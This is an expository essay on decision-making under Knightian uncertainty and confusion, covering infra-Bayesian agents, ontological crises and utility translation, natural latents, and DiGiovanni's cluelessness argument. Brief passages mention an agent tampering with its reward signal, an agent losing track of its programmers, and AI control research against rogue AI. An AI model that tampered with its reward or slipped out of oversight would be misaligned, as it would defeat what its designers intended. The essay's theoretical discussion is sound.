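A Bayesian who assumes that its bet affects neither the answers nor which question it gets will bet, whatever single distribution it adopts. One of the two answers to the question asked must have a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents. Suppose the Bayesian would bet yes on either question.

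| True answers | Probability | Question the predictor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | The second | −$1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | The first | −$1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

Its true expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, or −$0.475. Any other fixed way of betting has the same expected payoff, because the agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time.

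An infra-Bayesian can leave the predictor's choice open. Its set contains every joint distribution of answers and question asked that keeps the four combinations at 1/4 each. The pattern in the table is one of them, so betting yes has a worst case of −$0.475. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, and the agent declines. (If it had a coin whose tosses the predictor could not foresee, it could answer at random, be right half the time, and expect to gain 5 cents.)

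A Bayesian could also avoid this problem by including a hypothesis that the predictor chooses the question based on how the Bayesian is going to bet. The infra-Bayesian can avoid it without such a hypothesis, as long as it doesn't assume that it knows how the predictor chooses.

### What partial hypotheses let an agent learn

An agent that always assumes the worst is of little use unless it can learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent whose models assign each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. In each round, an adversary can use the agent's past behaviour to choose any distribution from the set that the true model assigns to the agent's action. One example is a robot that can assign fixed probabilities to its own movements but only sets of distributions to the behaviour of the people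 around it.

They measure the agent's regret against *V*\*, the best average reward that someone who knew the true model, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. Over *T* rounds with rewards *r*ₜ, the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Appel and Kosoy prove that, for two classes of problem, an agent can keep its total regret over *T* rounds to roughly √*T*. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. More than one model can be true of the same environment, and the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. It therefore benefits from a favourable environment if one of its models describes what makes that environment favourable.

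Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one, also with regret of roughly √*T*, for a special case in which linear equations connect the agent's action to the average outcome. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, which very probably rules out an efficient algorithm for them.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction. The learner may name several possible labels, and its answer counts as correct if it includes the right label and none that the true hypothesis excludes. Depending on the hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in *N* rounds is roughly constant, proportional to √*N*, or proportional to *N*, in which case the learner keeps making mistakes at a roughly steady rate.

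*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In the paper's main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one that pays 1 with 70% probability and one that pays 1 with 30% probability. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm pays better, but treats whether the world is risky as Knightian uncertainty. The paper measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

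| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior for "risky" | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior for "risky" | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior for "risky" | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of the Bayesian with the bad prior, but its caution makes it do worse when most worlds are safe. However, all of these agents had the risky world among their hypotheses. The Bayesian that did badly was overconfident rather than confused, so the experiment does not show how an infra-Bayesian agent performs when the true world is not among its hypotheses.

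### The case against planning for the worst

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that the maxmin rule is a poor way to be cautious. He notes that a Bayesian can make the same choices as a maxmin agent, including bets 1a and 2b on Ellsberg's urn, if it is certain that nature will settle every ambiguity against it after it has chosen. Soares faults the rule because no amount of favorable evidence would change such a Bayesian's mind. An ordinary Bayesian becomes defensive when it has reason to suspect an adversary, and can avoid ruinous bets by giving ruin a low enough utility.

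In his Game of Drawers, following the rule leads to a reckless choice. The player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (expected value $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (expected value $5) | Gain $10 |

If the player's uncertainty about the box is Knightian, the worst-case expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The maxmin rule therefore picks A, which loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares concludes that the rule makes the agent too defensive about one part of its uncertainty while letting it gamble freely on the rest, and that the line between the two parts is arbitrary.

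Where the line falls can greatly affect which bets an agent accepts. Suppose a tennis match is over, and an agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the probability that Anabel won is 0 or 1. Soares says that an agent following the maxmin rule would refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice, because in the worst case it picks the loser.

The infra-Bayesian answer is to reserve sets for what the agent cannot model. An agent can give two simple hypotheses about who won ordinary weights of 1/2 each, and with those weights it takes the bet. Kosoy left the odd-numbered bits open because an agent knows it might fail to predict them. This distinction is principled, but it does not settle every case. Aryal and colleagues made the riskiness of the world Knightian and the payoffs of the arms probabilistic. Nothing about computation required that choice, and their results depend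 on it.

### Paying not to know

The maxmin rule has another problem, which arises when bets are combined. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, *p*, is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two bets, one on heads and one on tails, each cost 50 cents and pay $1.10 if they win. The bet on heads has an expected gain of 1.10*p* − 0.50 dollars, which is −6 cents in the worst case, and the bet on tails has the same worst case. A maxmin agent refuses either bet alone but accepts both together, since the pair always gains 10 cents.

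Now let a second coin, known to be fair, decide which of the two bets the agent gets. If the agent must accept or refuse before that toss, accepting is worth

$$\tfrac12(1.10p - 0.50) + \tfrac12(1.10(1-p) - 0.50) = 0.05$$

whatever *p* is, so it accepts. If it sees the toss first, it refuses whichever bet comes up and gets nothing. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to see the toss before deciding.

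The trouble arises because the agent updates each distribution in its set separately and forgets the bet that did not come up. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of it. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, each element of the agent's belief consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and it gives a payoff function *f* the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds to its offset *b* what it expected from that course of events. Suppose the agent planned to accept either bet, and the fair coin selects the bet on heads. The offset for each *p* is then ½(1.10(1 − *p*) − 0.50), the contribution of the bet on tails. If the agent accepts the bet on heads, the total is 5 cents for every *p*. If it refuses, the total is just the offset, which is −3 cents when *p* is 0.6. The agent therefore accepts, as it had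 planned, and has no reason to avoid seeing the toss.

However, *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) proves that, under very general conditions, an agent that cares about ambiguity is open to a money pump, a series of choices that leaves it with a slightly worse version of something it could have kept for free. The proof assumes, among other things, that once an agent has learned something, only outcomes still compatible with it should matter. If a lottery has 500 numbers and someone learns that the winner is 5 or 18, the payoffs of the other 498 should make no difference.

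The infra-Bayesian agent appears to violate this assumption, since its decision about heads depends on a bet on tails that it knows it will not get. It may therefore avoid the money pump, but only by giving up a principle that is very plausible in the lottery. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done had events gone differently. The agent's updated beliefs therefore guide it in carrying out its plan, and other people cannot read them as a summary of the evidence alone.

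### Whether a set of probabilities represents confusion

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) observe that writers in different fields have explored similar ideas under names such as "unawareness", "unforeseen contingencies" and "Knightian uncertainty". But the conditions are distinct. Someone betting on Ellsberg's urn has Knightian uncertainty but is not confused, because they know every colour that could come out.

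The original repair agent had the opposite problem, and replacing its prior with a set of priors would not have helped. Suppose the set contained every prior that gives each of the agent's three causes a probability of at least 10%. After the first readings, the posterior probability of a worn bearing would range from 92% to 99.8%. Every prior in the set leaves out the voltage dip, so all of the posteriors would assign a high probability to the wrong cause.

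The voltage dip is a simple hypothesis, while infra-Bayesianism was designed for worlds too complex to model. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses still do better than a set of priors, because they can be true without being complete. The repair agent might have the hypothesis that a worn bearing always causes strong vibration, which leaves everything else about the pump open. If the pump stops without vibrating, the agent can rule out the bearing, although it has never thought of voltage. This covers unknown causes of things the agent can already describe, but not outcomes it has never conceived of, because the learner in Kosoy and Pathak's framework knows from the start every outcome it might observe and the reward for each.

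The guarantees also require at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true. If some worn bearings do not cause vibration, and the agent's other hypotheses are all false too, it is confused in the original sense and the regret bounds no longer apply. The agent could ensure that it has a true hypothesis by adding the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is true in every world. But that hypothesis resembles a catch-all whose likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1. It guarantees the agent nothing better than the worst possible outcome, and doesn't help it decide which part of the pump to replace.

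## The view that confusion reaches an agent's concepts and goals

The repair agent knows it wants a running pump, however badly it misjudges the fault. The disputes so far have mostly been about the agent's beliefs, on the assumption that it understands its goal. According to the argument from ontological crises, an agent can have accurate beliefs, be rightly confident in them, and still be confused because it no longer knows what its goal means.

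An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc treats a goal as a utility function that assigns a number to each state in the ontology. After his temperature-keeping agent switches to quantum physics, it may predict its instrument readings better than before. But its utility function takes the movements of atoms as input, and the new model may not contain atoms. More measurements will not help, because the agent may already be sure of every fact its new model can express.

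An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal that refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI does when it maximizes a reward signal. Such a goal still applies when the agent's physics changes, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may tamper with it.

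### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc instead looks for a way to translate the utility function. He works with finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. A matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *x*, and a matrix *A* holds the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

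The translation is a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

De Blanc looks for a φ that depends only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (not necessarily a true inverse), and asks how well each model can simulate the other. If the agent translates its current state from the new model into the old one, applies an action there, and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for that action.

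The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is zero if Q matches P, and large if Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. De Blanc adds up the divergences over all starting states and chooses the pair of maps that minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

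The first two terms test the old model as a simulation of the new one, and the last two test the reverse.

He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and this was the best after ten runs:

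| New location | Old location it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The fit between the models is poor in the middle. In the new model, an agent that moves right from location 3 always reaches location 4. In the old model, the same agent starts at location 2 or 3 and moves to 3 or 4, which translates back to new location 4 only 36% of the time. This mismatch adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.0, to the sum. De Blanc observes that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the old locations, which all return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but new location 3 does so only 28% of the time.

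The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If its goal had been to stand at old location 2, new location 2 would have a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of about 0.5. It is much less obvious that the agent should want this.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite state models, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models divide time differently, or if their states are continuous, so his temperature example remains unsolved.

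### When a concept comes apart

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent's designers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they let it consider only universes of classical atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the agent cannot conclude that carbon atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer.

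This may be an ordinary case of misspecification, but Arbital points out that an agent that believed in quarks and was indifferent to everything containing them would behave in the same way. A larger hypothesis space is therefore not enough. The agent must also decide that a "carbon atom" is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it.

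Rebinding can require a choice of values. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons would have no view on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and learning the physics would not settle it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of deserving the same concern. People can know all the relevant facts about chimpanzees' brains and still have to decide whether chimpanzees deserve that concern.

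An agent can face such choices without a revolution in physics. Safety researchers use the term model splintering for cases where an agent moves to a finer model and a concept that worked in the old model is no longer well defined in the new one. Suppose the owner rewards the repair agent for every hour that the pump is "running". In every case the agent has seen, either the motor turned and water flowed, or neither happened. The agent then learns about air locks, in which the motor turns but no water flows.

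| State of the pump | Old reward | If "running" means the motor turns | If "running" means water flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor turns, water flows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motor stopped, no water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor turns, no water | Not considered | 1 | 0 |

Both readings agree with every reward the agent has received. Splintering is a matter of degree, since the reasonable ways to extend a goal can disagree in a few rare cases or in most new ones. An agent that checked for such disagreement could respond by acting cautiously or asking the owner. Ordinary updating would not alert it to the disagreement. For example, AIXI would go from classical to quantum predictions by moving probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation.

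A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that these are many problems of varying difficulty under one name, and that a large group of them concerns how finely a model divides the world. The air lock case belongs to that group. It is easier than the quantum case because the agent's model still includes motors and water, so the agent can ask the owner which one matters. An agent can't always ask, though. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that identifies its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and so can no longer find them either.

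*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that designers specify a goal with descriptions, images or other clues, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. This is safer than attaching the goal to the wrong thing without any sign of error, but if a specification matched both turning motors and flowing water, the agent would still have to choose between them.

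### Concepts that survive translation

The same difficulty arises between two agents. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are things people infer but do not observe directly, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy does not just want to *believe* that they are. An AI that adopted this person's model of the world would inherit its mistakes, but the goal is undefined in a model without ghosts. "Tree" seems different, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

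*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function λ that turns each possible input ξ into a list of feature values. A linear translation from a second ontology λ̂ to λ is a linear function Ψ such that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. If such a Ψ exists, anyone using the second ontology can calculate every feature of the first. This definition requires an exact match, unlike De Blanc's φ, which is only the closest match available.

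Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to have a translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between the observations. Alice wants to be sure that hers, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. She can be sure exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

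- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent variable accounts for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice can determine Λ from either observation, so Λ is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's guarantee would then hold only if Λ were a function of X₁, and the same argument applies to X₂.

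Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about a distant one. If quantum physics makes the same predictions as the agent's earlier model about measurements on two portions of the gas, and explains their connection in its own terms, those terms approximately determine the temperature. De Blanc's agent can therefore keep its goal even if it has to give up its idea of atoms.

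The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Any variable that makes the two batches independent, such as the coin's bias, therefore determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

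Many concepts don't meet the conditions. If the repair agent unknowingly reads one pump in the morning and another in the afternoon, the morning readings may show a worn bearing and the afternoon readings a sound one, so "the state of the bearing" fails the redundancy condition. For some observations, no natural latent exists. Even when one does, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it.

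Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation applies a similar idea to models with many latent variables, each of which contributes to a particular group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theory. In the theory's ideal model, the variables behind any group of observations contain no more information than the observations themselves. If two agents have such models, each can work out any concept in the other's model from its own corresponding concept and the more general ones above it.

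Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. In an ontological crisis, an agent's old and new theories often disagree about the observations that caused the crisis. When they do, the guarantee covers only concepts that depend on observations the old theory predicted correctly.

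### Whether this is only uncertainty about the translation

Orthodox Bayesians can reply that an agent in an ontological crisis is simply unsure which translation of its goal is right. It can give each candidate translation *k* a probability *p*ₖ and value a state *s* at

$$V(s) = \sum_k p_k\, U_k(s)$$

where *U*ₖ is the agent's utility function under that translation.

This works well when there is a fact about what the goal means, because the agent is then only uncertain about that fact. Suppose the repair agent is 90% sure that by "running" the owner meant flowing water rather than a turning motor. One repair would keep the motor turning for 100 hours but the water flowing for only 20, and another would give 60 hours of both. The first gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 expected hours of what the owner meant, and the second gives 60, so the agent chooses the second unless it can ask the owner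 first.

A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is. No matter how an agent learned what "programmer" refers to, its beliefs about the referent should adjust along with its beliefs about physics. In the commenter's view, the trouble comes from writing a goal directly into a fixed ontology, which nobody should do anyway. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is still a problem. The argument is convincing for an agent that learned its concepts from examples, as long as the examples settle the new cases, but the repair agent's examples did not settle whether an air-locked pump is running.

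The Bayesian reply is weaker when no fact makes one translation right. In the corridor, φ sends new location 3 to old location 2 with a probability of about 50%, but the agent knows both models completely and knows where everything is. The old model had no middle location, so no observation could make the 50% more or less accurate. The 50% instead makes new location 3 worth about half as much as new location 2 to an agent whose goal was old location 2. Such an agent would choose new location 3 over a 40% chance of reaching new location 2, but not over a 60% chance. Bayes' rule gives no guidance on whether to choose 50% or another number, because the choice determines what the agent wants. Arbital similarly advises against having an agent optimize for a mixture of possible matches as if one of them were the true one, and recommends asking the programmers.

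The formula also needs all the utilities to be on one scale. If the agent gives equal probabilities to a translation that counts hours of turning and one that counts litres of water, it prefers ten more hours to one more litre. If the second translation counts millilitres instead, the agent prefers the litre, although its probabilities have not changed.

A larger hypothesis space does not remove the difficulty either. De Blanc suggests that one could replace the two ontologies with a single model that covers everything but gives utilities for only some of its states. The agent would never have to abandon its model, but it would still have to extend the utility function to the remaining states. An orthodox Bayesian could reply that the agent's preferences are incomplete but its *beliefs* are not defective. That seems right, but a Bayesian who says this grants the main point of the argument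 from ontological crises, which is that an agent can have complete and accurate probabilities over facts and still lack the concepts it needs to decide what to do.

People may face the same problem. Someone whose moral outlook rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy might learn that there are no ghosts. If they already know what they would want in that case, they can update. But they may not trust their first reaction, and may need to think about what they really cared about when they cared about the ghosts. They could not replace that thinking with a prediction of their reaction, even an accurate one.

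### How deep the confusion may go

De Blanc's agent at least keeps its observations, its probabilities and the idea of a goal. *Ontological Cluelessness*, an essay from September 2025, considers the possibility that humanity lacks the right basic categories for understanding the universe. Present science, philosophy and religion might be better than any similar scheme but much worse than a very different one. Weaker versions of the hypothesis keep ideas such as "concept" and "knowledge", while the strongest questions even these. Unlike radical scepticism, the hypothesis allows that people could one day know far more, whether by adding categories, by dropping the ones they have, or in some third way that nobody can describe in advance. The essay's examples of similar past advances include the invention of mathematics and of a formal theory of causality.

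The essay gives a 30% chance that humanity is in this condition, partly because evolution does not seem to have selected people strongly for understanding the universe or doing philosophy. It adds that the number is doubtful, because the missing ideas might overturn the concept of probability. An orthodox Bayesian could assign the 30% to a catch-all hypothesis such as "our basic categories are wrong". In the strongest version, however, "category" might itself be a confused idea, and assigning the 30% would then have the same problem as assigning a probability to "Charley the ant is hungry".

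The argument from evolution gives a reason not to assume that human categories are right, but little reason to think that any particular one is wrong. Some concepts look very secure. People and neural networks keep arriving at the number five, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would overturn what chemists know about table salt. Natural latents may help explain this, because a new theory that agrees about the relevant observations and explains how they are connected must still determine the old concept. This makes the weaker versions of the hypothesis more plausible than the strongest, but it cannot rule out the strongest, because the theorem about natural latents itself relies on probability.

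People may never run out of new confusions, even if they escape each particular one. As their understanding grows, so do the questions they care about, and they are drawn to the places where they are still confused. Someone still trying to prove a theorem is probably confused about something near it, or they would have finished. Mathematics and technology can supply such problems forever. One can picture understanding as a ball expanding in a high-dimensional space, with the things one understands well deep inside. In three dimensions, 27% of a ball's volume lies within the outer tenth of its radius. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% does. Any given point may end up deep inside as the ball grows, but nearly all of its volume is always close to the edge.

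On this view, nobody could turn all confusion into probabilities over the sentences of a perfectly clear language. Concepts are partly tools, useful because people can adapt them to new problems before knowing exactly what they mean. An advanced mind restricted to the clear language would probably rebuild looser ways of thinking inside it.

This prediction depends on how one measures confusion. Physicists are much less confused now about the questions they were asking in 1900, since general relativity and quantum mechanics have explained the anomalies of that time. But they may be as confused as ever about the questions they ask today, because nobody has reconciled the terms in which those two theories describe the world.

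## Whether the distinction changes what an agent should do

An agent that knows its hypotheses may be inadequate still has to act. Orthodox Bayesians would have it assign a probability to "something else" and then choose as a merely uncertain agent would. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about unawareness and ethics, argues that the two agents differ greatly when they aim to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In his view, that aim alone gives an agent aware that its hypotheses may be inadequate no reason to prefer any act to another.

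### DiGiovanni's argument

Under ordinary uncertainty, an agent can trade outcomes off against each other. Suppose act B saves two more lives than act A in world X, A saves one more life than B in world Y, and Y is three times as probable as X. Then A is better, because 3 × 1 is more than 1 × 2. The agent can make this comparison because it knows what each act does in each world.

A world in this sense is a complete description of how things go. People think in terms of hypotheses, such as "AI systems with bad goals take over", rather than worlds. Each hypothesis covers countless worlds of very different value, and some worlds fall under no hypothesis anyone has thought of. The altruist's values apply to worlds, so they do not assign a number to a hypothesis, and the agent has no given rate for trading off one hypothesis against another. It can make one up, but DiGiovanni thinks it then needs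 a reason to choose that rate over others.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single expected value with a set of them. The agent lists its hypotheses, including a catch-all, and describes several more specific versions of each. It gives every version a value, and keeps a set *P* of all the probability distributions over versions that seem reasonable. The "unawareness-inclusive expected value" of an act A is then

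$$\text{UEV}(A) = \{\, \mathbb{E}_p[v \mid A] : p \in P \,\}$$

One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in *P*. If the distributions disagree, the acts are incomparable, and the agent should suspend judgment between them.

Suppose the advantage of A over B lies somewhere in [−1, 3] under a hypothesis with probability 0.7, and somewhere in [−4, 2] under one with probability 0.3. If any value in one interval can go with any value in the other, the limits of the total are

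$$0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times (-4) = -1.9 \qquad\qquad 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.7$$

The advantage could be positive or negative, so neither act is better. The acts are not tied, because adding 0.1 to the value of A would break a tie, but here it only moves the interval to [−1.8, 2.8], which still includes positive and negative values. The rule also differs from maxmin, which always ranks the acts. If B means doing nothing, with a known value of 0, a maxmin agent does nothing because the worst case for A is below 0.

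DiGiovanni's own example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. The table gives two of his estimates of the research's effect, in arbitrary units of value.

| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
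| Malevolent people settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The estimates differ only in how good a future run by benevolent people would be, and DiGiovanni regards anything from 0.2 to 2 as plausible. Using finer categories helps only up to a point, since ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 categories. The agent also cannot assume that the hypotheses it has missed resemble the ones it has listed. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, and nobody knows which way this biases the list.

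DiGiovanni concedes that unawareness matters much less for local goals in familiar domains, such as treating a headache. The intervals are narrow in such cases. If the two intervals above were [0.8, 1.2] and [−1.2, −0.8], their midpoints would be the same, but the total would lie in [0.2, 0.6] and A would be better.

A local goal does not always settle the choice, though. When the repair agent used a range of likelihoods for its catch-all, it valued replacing the bearing at between −$241 and $665, and an inspection at $400. DiGiovanni's rule does not rank the two options. The repair agent can at least narrow the range by consulting repair records, but no comparable records exist for the far future.

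### Acting on a best guess

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) condenses the argument into three premises:

- **Normative:** to justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, one needs reason to expect that an idealized version of oneself, able to weigh up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- **Conceptual:** if one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no such reason in either direction.
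- **Empirical:** people's understanding of any pair of acts is that coarse.

An essay competition in August 2026 invited critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 entries and did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is weak evidence about the argument because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

The simplest reply is to act on a best guess. An agent that takes the midpoint of each interval in the first example gets an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 and chooses A. Michael Dickens argues in his shortlisted essay that everybody already acts this way. People can't show that a sandwich is unlikely to contain a danger outside their model, but they eat it anyway. Political forecasters also do well with precise probabilities, even though events they never thought of may occur. Dickens sees a continuum from dice through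 politics to the far future, with no point at which best guesses stop being reasonable.

DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. But he argues that people understand how sandwiches affect the body, and have eaten many safely, so every reasonable way of filling in the details favors eating. A comparison becomes arbitrary, on his view, when the answer depends on how one fills in the details. This seems right about the interval [−1, 3], since nothing in it favors 1 over 0 or 2. Dickens's strongest point is that applying any past record to a new case also takes judgment, so DiGiovanni has to explain why judgment may settle whether to eat the sandwich but not questions about the far future. He answers that weak evidence leaves a wide interval, which is plausible but depends on how wide the reader thinks the interval is.

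A more pragmatic reply is that if the argument is right, no act is better than another, so an agent loses nothing by assuming the argument is wrong. Crisford starts from this thought in *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) but finds some of DiGiovanni's answers to it convincing. One is that agents have other reasons for acting, such as honesty. Suppose A requires breaking a promise, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.3. An agent that acts on its best guess breaks the promise to gain 0.4. An agent that finds the consequences incomparable has only the promise as a reason to choose, so it keeps the promise. In this case the distinction between confusion and uncertainty changes what the agent does.

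### Whether unknown effects cancel out

An agent could also assume that the effects it has not thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and ignore them. Dickens compares these effects to two hidden piles of weights. The owner's right-handedness may suggest that the right pile is heavier, while reading from left to right may suggest the opposite. Dickens expects neither pile to be heavier on average.

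DiGiovanni objects that having reasons on both sides is different from having reasons of exactly equal weight. He imagines someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter supporting one. If the number rises to 40,000, the evidence for a pause is slightly stronger. If the considerations had balanced exactly, the extra signatures would be enough to favor a pause, which DiGiovanni finds implausible. Dickens accepts this consequence because the extra signatures would teach him something.

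DiGiovanni also argues that discovering one unforeseen effect should change an agent's view of the effects it hasn't discovered, so a perfect balance would not last. A commenter replies that the agent should follow whichever direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni answers that discoveries suggest several directions at once. Finding a new danger in a plan may mean that more dangers remain, or that the agent has been looking mainly for dangers and has missed the benefits.

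### Where coarse understanding begins

One shortlisted entry accepts the argument for most real choices but leaves open where it starts to apply. It describes a series of choices, each less clear than the last. Someone who thinks human extinction would be bad has good reason not to press a button that is certain to cause it. They also have good reason to stop a hostile superintelligence from attempting it, although survivors of an attempt might be more careful afterwards. Persuading a government to spend more on nuclear non-proliferation is harder to judge, because rivals might see it as a threat. Suspending judgment becomes right somewhere along the series, but some choices that people really face may come before that point.

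In the first example, if the midpoints stay fixed, A becomes better once both intervals shrink to less than 0.4/2.3, or about 17%, of their original width. But this assumes that the agent knows the endpoints exactly.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects to having a line at all. Under DiGiovanni's rule, an act worth between −0.001 and 1,000,000 is no better than doing nothing, but a scrap of evidence that raises the lower limit to 0.001 makes it better without qualification. Vinding suggests a measure that comes in degrees. If the interval includes zero, the degree to which the act is better than doing nothing is

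$$D = \frac{\text{midpoint}}{\text{half the width}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The act with the huge upside scores almost 1. If B is doing nothing, A scores 0.4/2.3, or 0.17, a weak reason in its favor.

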